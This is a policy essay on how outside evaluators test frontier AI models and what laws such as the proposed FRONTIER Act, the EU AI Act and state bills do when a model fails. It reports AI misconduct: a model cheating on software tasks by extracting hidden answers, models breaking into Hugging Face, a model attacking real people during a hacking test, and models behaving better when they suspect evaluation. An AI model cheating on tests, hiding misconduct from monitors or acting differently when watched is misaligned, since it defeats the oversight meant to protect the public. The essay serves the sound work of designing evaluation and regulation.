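There is a decent argument for limiting evaluators' liability, because a laboratory that earns $20 million a year couldn't survive a claim for 1,000 deaths and might not find an insurer willing to cover one. Few sensible people would enter the business on those terms. But Congress could cap an evaluator's liability at, say, five years of its fees instead of removing nearly all of it. A laboratory that had skipped the student study and copied last year's conclusions would then risk money as well as its licence. The bill forbids evaluators from knowingly misrepresenting facts, but the fines in that section are for developers, so a lying evaluator would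 mainly risk its licence, and perhaps prosecution under the general law on false statements to federal agencies.

Gujarat's old system also had qualifications and certificates that could be taken away, and it still produced all those false readings. The FRONTIER Act improves on it with stricter conflict-of-interest rules and by letting the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to reproduce an evaluator's findings. But the developer still hires and pays the evaluator, which is the arrangement the Gujarat experiment changed. A short amendment could have the Under Secretary assign evaluators and pay them from a pooled fee, which would probably do more for honest reporting than adding requirements to the application form.

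### Evaluators who certify themselves

Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that drops the licence. Politico published a leaked copy in October 2026, and *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares it with the FRONTIER Act. Both would require outside evaluators to assess developers for catastrophic risk. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. The draft would also make it hard for officials to block a model.

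Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI objects that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Bullock calls this inevitable, which may be too strong, since some evaluators are non-profits that care about their reputations. But if nine evaluators refuse to pass Tarn-4 without a proper study and a tenth passes it after four days of textbook questions, Tarn can satisfy the law by hiring the tenth. Gujarat's plants found auditors like that even among those the state had certified.

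Self-certification could let a new law start working sooner, because evaluators wouldn't have to wait for an understaffed office to license them. It would also prevent officials from refusing a licence to an evaluator whose findings embarrassed the government, which is a plausible worry after what happened to Burns. But Congress could address that worry by requiring written reasons for a refusal and allowing appeals to a court. Self-certification gives up more than it needs to, because it leaves the government unable to remove an incompetent evaluator. Anthropic's head of federal affairs suggested after the leak that future proposals would address some of the criticisms, so the company may not defend this part of the draft for long.

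California is trying something in between. Lost Coast Outpost reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws in September 2026. One sets standards for independent verification organisations, and the other creates a registry of AI evaluators. Newsom also asked a group of experts to recommend whether evaluators should work inside the most advanced developers and what counts as an adequate audit. Buyers can at least use a registry to check who an evaluator is, but being listed doesn't make an evaluator good at testing.

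A Massachusetts Senate bill would require more testing than either federal text. Large developers would have to undergo a third-party audit and also engage at least one third party to evaluate their models for each category of catastrophic risk. An auditor who is good at checking records may know nothing about viruses, so separate evaluations make it more likely that a biologist would test Tarn-4. The FRONTIER Act allows specialist subcontractors but doesn't require them. Under the Massachusetts bill, developers would still choose their own evaluators and could look for the most lenient one in each category.

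Anthropic and the advocacy groups Encode and Secure AI Project support the proposal, while OpenAI objects and suggests a yearly third-party audit like the one in Illinois, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. OpenAI also warned against "fragmented oversight" across the country. That concern is reasonable if ten states demand ten different virology tests, but a state could avoid much of the cost by accepting an equivalent test done elsewhere. Illinois's audit isn't a substitute for the Massachusetts evaluations if it checks only the company's conduct and not the model.

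Anthropic backs compulsory evaluations in Massachusetts, but its draft federal law would displace state laws on frontier AI such as those in California, New York and Illinois, and probably a similar one in Massachusetts. The company may want strong state rules until there is a federal law. Even so, its draft would replace a requirement for specialist evaluations with one that any self-certified evaluator could meet.

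### Too few evaluators

All of these schemes need people who can test a frontier model properly, and there aren't many. The AI Evaluator Forum has only twelve member organisations (Bak-Coleman, 2026, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*), and not all of them could take on a whole developer. If six developers each needed a permanent team of 15, that would require 90 specialists, not counting any needed to repeat tests. Gyges thinks METR already has too few staff to be a serious check even on Anthropic alone.

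The FRONTIER Act makes an awkward allowance for a shortage of evaluators. The duty to retain an evaluator begins a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one with room for a client. The duty never begins if no applicant qualifies, but one small qualifying firm is enough to start the one-year wait for every very large developer, even though the firm may have room for only one of them. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, would report to Congress each year on the number of licensed evaluators, their capacity and their independence, which would reveal a shortage but not train more evaluators.

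Ordinary contractors could supply some of the missing staff. Booz Allen, a large defence and technology contractor, already evaluates AI systems for clients. But its head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi that many existing evaluations concentrate on performance and leave out, for example, how often a model creates software vulnerabilities. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. They would have the skill, but they would also have an interest in failing a competitor and would get a close look at its secrets.

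Strict conflict-of-interest rules make the shortage of testers worse, because many qualified testers learned the skill by building these models. Suppose a country has 200 qualified testers, and 120 of them have worked for a developer in the past three years. Banning those 120 from all testing would leave 80. Banning them only from testing their former employer's models would let most of them test other companies' models. Some might still be lenient towards an industry they hoped to rejoin, but a regulator can watch for that more easily than it can find 120 new experts.

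### Attacks on evaluators' neutrality

Critics have also criticized the existing evaluators. METR has received the most attention, partly because it investigated the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee has also left to work at METR. In disclosures quoted by Gyges, METR itself reports that it has staff with "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and a shared office that hosts some of them.

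METR deserves credit for disclosing this, and a marriage isn't evidence that anyone changed a finding. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit. But Gyges fairly compares the situation to accounting, where auditors would usually have to recuse themselves from auditing someone they had lived with or dated. A small field may not be able to apply that rule everywhere, but it could at least keep people with the closest ties off a particular investigation and publish the reasons when it can't.

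Other attacks concern effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and effort can do the most good. Its donors have put a great deal into preventing AI disasters, and Bak-Coleman argues that much of the evaluation field grew with their funding. Bak-Coleman also points to people who have moved between developers, funders and evaluators. The chief executive of Guidelight, for example, was previously a policy adviser at OpenAI and ran an AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Curi found that some White House officials and AI executives also see the existing groups as too close to the leading companies.

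These accusations describe opposite biases. An evaluator that hopes for work from Tarn has a reason to play down a danger, while one whose donors believe that AI could kill everyone may have a reason to exaggerate it. Exaggeration is less worrying in a regime meant to catch catastrophes, but a false alarm could still keep a useful model from hospitals or give a hostile government an excuse to block it.

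Donors' investments complicate this further. Bak-Coleman complains that AEF-1 doesn't require an evaluator's donors to disclose their stakes in AI companies. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two of the largest donors to AI safety work, were early investors in Anthropic. A donor in that position could gain from a favorable report on Anthropic or a harsh one on OpenAI, whatever the donor believes about existential risk from AI. It would be easy to require major donors to disclose their stakes, and the FRONTIER Act's rules on funding transparency could include this requirement.

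Replacing METR with people who have never worked in AI safety would remove the suspicion of bias, but the testing would almost certainly be poor. A more practical idea, from the Forum's letter, is for each developer to admit several evaluators with different views and let them say publicly where they disagree. If a laboratory funded by worried donors and a defence contractor with no interest in effective altruism both find that Tarn-4 takes students from four steps to thirteen, their politics hardly matter. If only one of them finds this, the regulator knows which test to repeat.

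## Running a test that can reveal a problem

Even a laboratory with no stake in Tarn can wrongly report that Tarn-4 is harmless if it doesn't try hard enough to elicit the model's capabilities. Poor tools, a single attempt at each task or too little time can make a dangerous model look safe, while criminals who later use Tarn-4 can keep trying for weeks. Tarn benefits from these testing mistakes without doing anything dishonest.

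### How much effort changes the score

AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows how large the effect can be. The institute's researchers varied how many tokens models could use on each task, and estimated the longest hacking tasks, in hours of skilled human work, that a model could complete 80% of the time. For the best models, this rose from about two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to about 14 hours with 50 million.

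A small token budget cuts off the longest tasks first, because the tokens a model needs rise roughly in line with the time a person would take. One of AISI's simulated networks takes an expert about 20 hours to break into, and no model managed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a test capped at 10 million would have recorded a failure for every model. Newer models also gain more from a larger budget, so a regulator who tests each year's models on the same small budget will underestimate how quickly they are improving.

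More computation doesn't raise scores on every test. On a healthcare benchmark, scores levelled off within the usual token budget. AISI thinks the gains are largest where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. A virology test may therefore need fewer tokens than a hacking test, but it still needs a biologist who knows what to ask.

One way to deal with weak testing is to accept a low score only if it had stopped rising before the test ended. AISI is trying to work out budgets large enough to show this. But the rule might never accept a hacking test, since *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no levelling off in seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. It would be more practical to require at least the budget a serious attacker could afford, and to publish scores at several budgets. If a million tokens cost $5,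 ten attempts at each of 100 tasks, with 50 million tokens an attempt, would cost $250,000. Many university groups couldn't pay that, but it is little compared with the $200 million that failing would cost Tarn.

Scores can also be too high. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR wanted to estimate how long a task the model could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 if it counted as success. Leaving out the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. It had also begun to run out of hard tasks, and its measurements become unreliable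 above 16 hours, according to The Decoder.

### What each kind of access can show

Evaluators can also miss a danger because they have the wrong version of the model or too little information about it. Each kind of access helps answer different questions.

| Access | Questions it helps to answer | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What can an ordinary customer get from the product? How well do its refusals hold? | What the model could do without safeguards |
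| Version without safeguards | How dangerous is the model if someone gets past the filters or steals the weights? | How hard it is to get past the filters |
| Reasoning text | How did the model reach its answer? Did it cheat, or suspect a test? | Anything the model didn't write down |
| Internal activity | Did the model recognise a test without writing so? Does its conduct change if testers suppress that recognition? | How the company uses and supervises the model |
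| Company records and staff | What has the model done inside the company? Which tests and incidents has the company not reported? | Anything nobody recorded or will discuss |

Suppose the public version of Tarn-4 refuses 98 of 100 virology questions. A laboratory with only this version can't tell whether the model could answer those questions without its safeguards. It could find out by testing a copy that has none, but it would still need the public version to measure how easily an attacker could get the answers.

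Evaluators can't answer some questions by prompting a model, because the questions are about the company. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists several, including whether a developer's internal agents could do serious harm undetected, and whether training may have hidden evidence of worse conduct. If a company trains its model to stop each kind of misbehaviour its monitors detect, a later model with a clean record may be well behaved, or it may have learned to avoid detection.

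METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's fairly open misconduct somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also have noticed something worse. A successor with a much cleaner record could worry METR more, because it might be hiding its misconduct rather than behaving better. Finding out which is true takes deep access to a company's internal systems, which METR says an ordinary test before release doesn't provide.

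Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of assurance, which rise as auditors see more and take less on trust. They describe the lowest level as the best of current practice and recommend the next one as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At the top level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but they say neither of the upper two levels is feasible yet. Requiring the top level by law now would lead to either no audits or false claims of reaching it.

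### What evaluators went without

Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, METR had ten business days to test it. METR ran only a few tests itself and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. AISI didn't get the model before release. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute.

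Evaluators who get much better access may still have to accept conditions. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models, the models' raw reasoning and a good deal of private information. Each company could withdraw silently until it approved the use of its private information, so readers might never have known if a fifth company had joined and then left. The companies could also remove private details, and METR mentioned removals only when it thought the missing details were highly relevant to its conclusions. METR says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly to protect its relations with the companies. It stands by its conclusions but says the exercise wasn't designed to provide robust accountability.

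OpenAI also had the right to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR understood this as a check for trade secrets and changed none of its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on private information. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, since readers couldn't have learned it from the test results.

### When a model recognises a test

Tests of how a model behaves usually put it in an invented situation. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while acting as research assistants in a simulated AI company. Such a test is informative only if the model would do the same in a real company. Evaluators have reason to doubt this because a model may recognize that it is probably being tested, which is called evaluation awareness.

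Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that Tarn-4 behaves well only when it suspects a test. A model that always behaves well would pass 99% of the time, and one that behaves well only for testers would pass 98%. If Tarn-4 passes, the evaluator should lower the estimate only from 10% to 9.9%. Bad conduct would be much stronger evidence, because a model that always behaves well would rarely show it.

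Models now commonly suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a test in which a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Anthropic used a narrower measure, searching the model's internal activity for signs that it treated a situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. It found strong enough signs in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about how the model's behaviour changed, or by how much. This is a good objection, because a regulator can't correct a result without knowing whether awareness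 made it better or worse.

Evidence on whether models behave differently when told they are being tested is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in a situation that tempted it to take a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% after peralice added a line saying that the situation was part of a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour". The same line lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one situation, and peralice calls it very tentative.

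OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found something different in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured substantially improved its results, and telling it the wrong purpose made them substantially worse. This may explain the Fable result, because the added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured. If so, evaluators should worry more about whether a model can guess the right answer than about whether it suspects a test.

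Awareness can also distort results in less obvious ways. In early 2026 Apollo Research couldn't get meaningful results on how Claude Opus 4.6 behaves, because the model was too aware of being tested. When Anthropic suppressed the internal activity linked to that awareness, the model became modestly more willing to follow harmful instructions. Apollo Research (2026) expects the problem to become harder to detect as models improve.

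A model can also mistake real life for a test. During one of AISI's hacking evaluations in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often decided, for bad reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper advises evaluators to treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model thought nothing was real. Developers therefore shouldn't be able to dismiss a bad result by saying the model had noticed the test.

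### What Volkswagen's cars did in the laboratory

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the standard example of a product that behaved differently under test. American regulators approved new cars after a laboratory test in which each car followed a fixed pattern of speeds on rollers. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesels with software that detected the test from signs such as a steering wheel that didn't turn. The software ran the pollution controls properly during the test but turned them down on the road, so the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides there, which damage the lungs.

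In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, paid a team at West Virginia University to measure diesel cars' emissions on ordinary roads with portable instruments. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, though both met the limit in the laboratory. A BMW driven on similar routes mostly stayed within the limit, which made faulty instruments an unlikely explanation.

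The team published its results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled about 500,000 cars, but regulators measured them again and found little improvement. In September 2015, the company admitted what it had done, after regulators made clear they wouldn't approve its next diesels. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

AI evaluators have the same basic problem. A fixed, recognisable test mainly shows how a product behaves in that test, so someone has to measure the product in ordinary use to find out whether the result holds there. But Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to detect the test, so investigators could find the code and prosecutors could charge the people responsible. A model may learn to tell tests from real work without anyone intending it, and its developer could then truthfully swear to not having built in that ability.

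Exhaust is also much easier to measure than catastrophic conduct. A diesel car emits nitrogen oxides on every trip, so the team needed only a few cars. A model might do something disastrous once in ten million tasks, and waiting for that to happen in real use is too dangerous. Real use is better for studying common, minor misconduct, such as taking shortcuts or hiding mistakes, which may give some warning of more serious misconduct. AI evaluators do have one advantage over the West Virginia team, because they can copy a model and repeat the same situation a thousand times with one detail changed.

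### Remedies and what they cost

Undisclosed tests, like those Hassabis's industry-funded body would build, may not stay secret for long, because evaluators often test a model on its developer's servers, where the developer could read the questions. Evaluators therefore have to keep replacing the tests. If each new one took five months, as Zero Energy did, a regulator that wanted three a year would need at least two teams. Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. AISI once gave a model a hacking test that was accidentally impossible to solve. An unnoticed mistake like that could make a dangerous model look weak. Publishing tests after their last use would let outsiders check most of them, though a few would reveal too much about weapons to be published. A model might still recognize a new test as a test, so evaluators also have to make it realistic, for example by basing it on records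 of real work.

Testing the version that customers will get prevents a developer from submitting one model and selling another. Such a mismatch can happen without any intent to deceive. METR's published observations on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 23 September 2026, concern an early version, and Anthropic released the model 47 days later, on 9 November. A developer could give the regulator a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters them, and the regulator could compare it with the code for the released model. This costs almost nothing. The bigger drawback is delay, because a late change to the weights means repeating at least some of the tests. Evaluators would also need to check filters and other software around the model separately, because the fingerprint doesn't cover them.

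Observing real use is the closest equivalent to driving the car on the road. OpenAI has started to track how its models' behavior differs between tests and real use. But its customers may not want outsiders to read their conversations, and the evidence comes only after the model is on sale. Studying internal use avoids much of this. If Tarn's engineers work with Tarn-4 for six weeks before release, evaluators could study records of that work without seeing any customer's data. They would learn little about how criminals might use the model, since Tarn's engineers presumably aren't trying to misuse it.

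Evaluators should also have to disclose failed runs, including crashes, broken tests and attempts in which the model cheated. Suppose a laboratory tests Tarn-4 under five set-ups and reports only the lowest score. That score is accurate, but readers wouldn't know that the model scored three times as high under another set-up. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* favours as much openness as possible, so that others can judge a test's quality and limits and repeat it where feasible. The institute accepts that evaluators should withhold some details, such as weapons-related test questions and ways of defeating safeguards. A workable rule would require evaluators to publish the number of runs and the outcome of each, and to give the full records only to the regulator.

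The easiest remedy is to begin every report with a complete statement of the limits on the evaluator's access. It would list the version tested, the dates, the computing budget, everything the evaluator asked for and didn't get, and who could edit the report. If Tarn refused to provide a copy without safeguards, the regulator would learn this at once and could ask why. Evaluators who depend on a developer's goodwill may hesitate to publish this information, so the law should require all of them to do so. Developers could publish similar warnings about their own tests, as OpenAI did in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which states that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

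### Secrets on both sides

Developers have good reasons to be careful about access, since a thief who copied a model's weights could run it without safeguards, and a competitor could use its reasoning text to train a rival. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which sets out the practices of leading developers, warns that outsiders may be unable to repeat a test fully if doing so would reveal trade secrets or sensitive techniques. It adds that it is often difficult to get a nearly identical version of the model and complete records of the original test. Developers control both, so a law could remove much of this difficulty.

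Evaluators can also be a security risk. After the July incident, AISI paused its most dangerous hacking tests. It resumed most evaluations around the start of October, with tighter control of internet access and live monitoring, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A small laboratory might struggle to afford the same protection. This is a reason to set security requirements for evaluators, but a weak reason to leave testing to developers, because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests.

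Evaluators don't need their own copies of all confidential material. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material at the company's offices, under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest using AI to summarise material that no outsider may see, though auditors would need some way to check the summary. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* draws on a more ordinary arrangement, in which Anthropic gave METR five passages missing from the public version of a risk report, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark where its conclusions depended on this private evidence.

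Protecting the evaluator's secrets at the same time is harder. If the laboratory tests Tarn-4 on Tarn's computers, the weights stay safe but Tarn may see the tests. Sending the weights to the laboratory would keep the tests secret, but the weights could then be stolen from there too. A government facility that both sides trust may be worth the expense for the few tests that must stay secret. Most other tests can run on Tarn's computers, as long as the laboratory then assumes that Tarn has seen them.

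The Frontier Model Forum's approach lets developers decide when to bring in outside evaluators and how deep the assessment goes. Under a mandate, it makes more sense for the evaluator to state what access it needs and for the developer to take any objection to the regulator, which would need the legal power to settle it. The developer could still ask to remove real secrets from the public report. For example, Tarn could keep the design of its filters private, but it couldn't remove the finding that students with Tarn-4 completed thirteen steps.

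## Deciding what follows a failed test

The laboratory has reported that Tarn-4 failed its test. Whether the model still goes on sale on 1 March depends on the legal consequence of failing. Legislators have to choose that consequence and decide what happens if nobody imposes it in time.

### From publication to prison

The mildest consequence is publishing the result. Customers who read that Tarn-4 failed may buy from Corvane instead, but most of the people a virus could kill are not Tarn's customers, so they can't protect themselves by switching. Publishing this failure would also show anyone who wants to grow a virus which model to use, so a regulator might hold back the details until Tarn had fixed the safeguards.

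A regulator can go further and order a correction. Tarn would have to strengthen its filters by a fixed date, and the laboratory would attack them again. If Tarn may sell the model in the meantime, the public bears the risk until that date.

Limits on use can reduce the risk sooner. Tarn might have to block detailed answers about virology for everyone except vetted research institutes. That would cost Tarn much less than a ban, since most customers never ask about viruses. But Tarn would need filters to recognise these questions, and the laboratory may have just shown that Tarn's filters don't work.

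Suspension takes the model off sale or stops the company using it. It works only while the model runs on computers Tarn controls. If Tarn has published the weights, people will have copied them and no order can get the copies back, so refusing permission for a downloadable model is useful only before release.

Fines punish the company without making Tarn-4 any safer, so they work better as a way to enforce the other measures than as a substitute for them. A fine can also be milder than a suspension. Two months off the market would cost Tarn $200 million, while California's law caps fines at $1 million per violation.

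Prison is the most severe penalty, and a company can't take it on behalf of its employees. It is a reasonable punishment for forging a result or defying an order to stop. Imprisoning people over a bad score would be a mistake, because engineers who could go to prison for finding a danger would have a good reason not to look for one.

### What happens when the evaluator is late

Under a rule of "no release until passed", Tarn-4 stays off the market until someone approves it, while under "release unless stopped", Tarn can release it on 1 March unless someone with the power to object does so first. American drug law uses both. A company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, but it can usually start testing one on people 30 days after applying, unless the agency objects.

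OpenAI proposed something weaker than either in a blueprint for a federal law, published on 2 June 2026. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, but it could only recommend changes. Developers would decide whether to release them and would publish the findings along with their response. If CAISI missed its deadline, for instance because it had too few staff, the developer could release the model "without penalty".

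Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed the blueprint provision by provision that month. She concluded that these terms make a mandatory evaluation closer to an advisory one, and that the duty would bind developers least when CAISI was most overloaded. A few simultaneous submissions could overload it. If CAISI had three teams that each needed 30 days per model, and five developers submitted models in the same week, two of the models could go on sale untested. A developer could also cause this deliberately by submitting at a busy time or answering CAISI's questions slowly.

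Treating silence as refusal is risky too, because an official can keep a model off the market for months by doing nothing, without giving a reason that a court could examine. An honest but understaffed agency could cause the same delay by accident. Khan accepts that OpenAI's plan has the merit of not letting a single government censor decide whether a company can release a model, though it also removes the only power to block a release outright.

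Khan suggests giving a late evaluator a time-limited extension instead of giving the developer automatic permission. This is roughly how American merger law works. Companies planning a large merger usually have to notify the government and wait 30 days. Officials can extend the wait by demanding more information, but they generally have to go to court to stop the merger. For Tarn-4, the laboratory might get 30 days, plus one 30-day extension if the agency explained in writing what was still missing. Days when Tarn withheld access would not count. Once the time ran out, Tarn could release the model unless the agency had objected. Downloadable models would need the stricter default, because a late objection to one achieves almost nothing.

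An extension helps only if staff are available to use the extra time. Khan expects expert staff to be scarcer than computing power, even with the roughly $100 million a year that an earlier House draft implied for CAISI.

### One failure under six sets of rules

Suppose Tarn is large enough for all these rules to apply and plans to sell Tarn-4 in America and Europe. On 1 February its evaluator reports that the safeguards are inadequate because skilled attackers got past the filters in an afternoon. The evaluator recommends three corrections but doesn't find an imminent danger, because it knows of nobody planning an attack.

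| Rules | Who must act | Can Tarn release on 1 March? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Tarn must reply to the evaluator within 14 days | Yes, unless the Secretary of Commerce separately finds an imminent risk |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | The Commerce Department would have to persuade a court that the risk was imminent | Yes |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission would have to investigate and then demand changes | Yes, until the Commission restricts the model |
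| California SB 53 | The state attorney general would have to sue | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | The state would have to sue, once the law is in effect | Yes |
| Illinois SB 315 | An auditor must check yearly whether Tarn follows its framework | Yes |

Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, Tarn has until 15 February to describe what it has done or intends to do about the three corrections. The evaluator then has until 22 February to judge whether that is adequate. Tarn's formal reply to the Under Secretary, including the evaluator's opinion, and the public summary of the original verdict aren't due until 3 March, two days after Tarn-4 goes on sale.

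The bill does not clearly require Tarn to carry out the corrections. The duties that a developer can be fined for breaching, listed in section 5(p), include giving the evaluator access, describing the corrections and publishing the report, but not repairing the safeguards. If Tarn honestly replies that it will do very little, the evaluator can call the reply inadequate, but the bill prescribes no further step. The Under Secretary can order another assessment to check the corrections, but a second bad verdict only leads to the same exchange of letters.

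A regulation might fill this gap. Section 3(c)(4) requires the Under Secretary to write "provisions regarding circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". Only evaluators hold licences, and the clause is in the part of the bill about overseeing them, so it may mean that evaluators must correct their own work. Even if it also covers developers, the fines in section 5(p) are for breaches of section 5, not of rules made under section 3. Section 5 refers to "corrective action obligations", and the Attorney General can ask a court to enforce that section. But Congress wouldn't have written a duty to make the repairs, so the judge would have to infer one.

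The Under Secretary may do better to add a promise to the minimum contents of safety frameworks that developers won't release a model until its evaluator has accepted the corrections. The promise would be enforceable because breaking a framework is already an offence under the bill. Tarn would probably sue, arguing that Congress would have banned such releases itself if it had wanted to. It would be simpler for Congress to add a sentence to section 5 requiring developers to make the necessary corrections before release, with a right of appeal.

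Anthropic's draft offers even less in this case. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that evaluators would assess models every 180 days and a federal court in Washington could suspend a model for an initial 45 days. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve harm on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act. *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) adds that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. An evaluator that found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it. Tarn's evaluator found no such risk, so the Commerce Department would have no case to bring. On Bot Mutiny's account, the draft would also not cover a model that helped someone make a nerve agent, whereas the FRONTIER Act covers chemical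 weapons.

The European Union has more power, but the evaluator's report doesn't trigger it automatically. The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Article 91 lets it demand documents from Tarn. If the documents are insufficient, or it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate Tarn-4 itself or appoint experts to do so under Article 92. If that evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, Article 93 lets the Commission request better safeguards. It can also request that Tarn restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If Tarn refuses such a request, the Commission can fine it under Article 101.

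The European rules are stronger for this kind of failure because the Commission doesn't have to show that a disaster is imminent, and because the Act already requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Tarn could therefore break the law by leaving its safeguards inadequate, even if it had answered every letter on time. But officials have to work through each step, and Tarn can sell the model until they finish. Tarn could also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding instead of imposing its own measures.

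Under the American state laws, the consequences depend mainly on what Tarn has promised. SB 53 imposes monetary penalties on developers that break the commitments in their own frameworks, as Anthropic pointed out when it endorsed the bill. If Tarn promised in its framework that no model would go on sale with filters this weak, California's attorney general could sue for up to $1 million per violation. If Tarn promised only to "consider" outside findings, there may be nothing to sue over. New York allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The yearly audit in Illinois makes it more likely that someone will notice a broken promise.

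New York's legislature originally passed a stricter rule that banned releasing any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped it. This fits a pattern that CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes, in which the most demanding state proposals failed and the ones closer to existing industry practice became law.

A federal law could temporarily remove even these duties. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would displace state rules immediately but give developers at least a year to publish their federal frameworks. During that year, Tarn might have no enforceable framework under either system. Khan warns of the same gap in OpenAI's blueprint, which would also displace state laws. The easiest solution is to keep each state duty in force until its federal replacement takes effect.

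### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

The Secretary of Commerce can suspend or restrict a model whatever its evaluator concluded, but only if the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of harm on the bill's scale. Read literally, the definition covers a risk that exists now even if the disaster is years away, so Tarn-4 might qualify on the day it went on sale. A more ordinary reading of "imminent" requires the disaster itself to be close. A court would probably prefer the second reading, because the first makes the word "imminent" nearly redundant. But the evaluator and the Secretary would have to interpret the definition before a court did, and they might disagree.

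If the evaluator discovers that people using a trial version are already asking Tarn-4 for help with the last steps of growing the virus, it must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary may then issue an order but doesn't have to. The bill sets no deadline for that decision and doesn't require the Secretary to give reasons for refusing.

The first order is provisional and lasts at most 45 days. The Secretary needs only a preliminary determination to issue it, but normally has to give Tarn notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close to allow that. Tarn has 10 days after receiving the order to request a hearing, which an officer chosen by the Secretary may conduct. The Secretary then has 30 days to decide, and must show that adequate evidence supports the order. If Tarn requests the hearing on day 10 and the Secretary takes all 30 days,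 the Secretary has five days left to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses.

A final order needs a written finding that sets out the facts. The order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time by making a new finding. It can be much narrower than a ban, for example allowing only vetted institutes to use Tarn-4 or restricting the model until Tarn adds a particular safeguard. It must include the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary has 14 days to answer a request to do so. By default, the order also covers modified versions of Tarn-4 and later models trained substantially on its outputs, so Tarn couldn't get round it by releasing a copy under another name.

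Tarn can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and then appeal. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. The judge decides only whether the Secretary acted lawfully and reasonably. Unless Tarn argues that the law itself is unconstitutional, no court can review a provisional order until a final one exists, so the Secretary could avoid review by letting the provisional order lapse. Tarn would still lose about $150 million during the 45 days the order lasted, based on its loss of $200 million for two months off the market.

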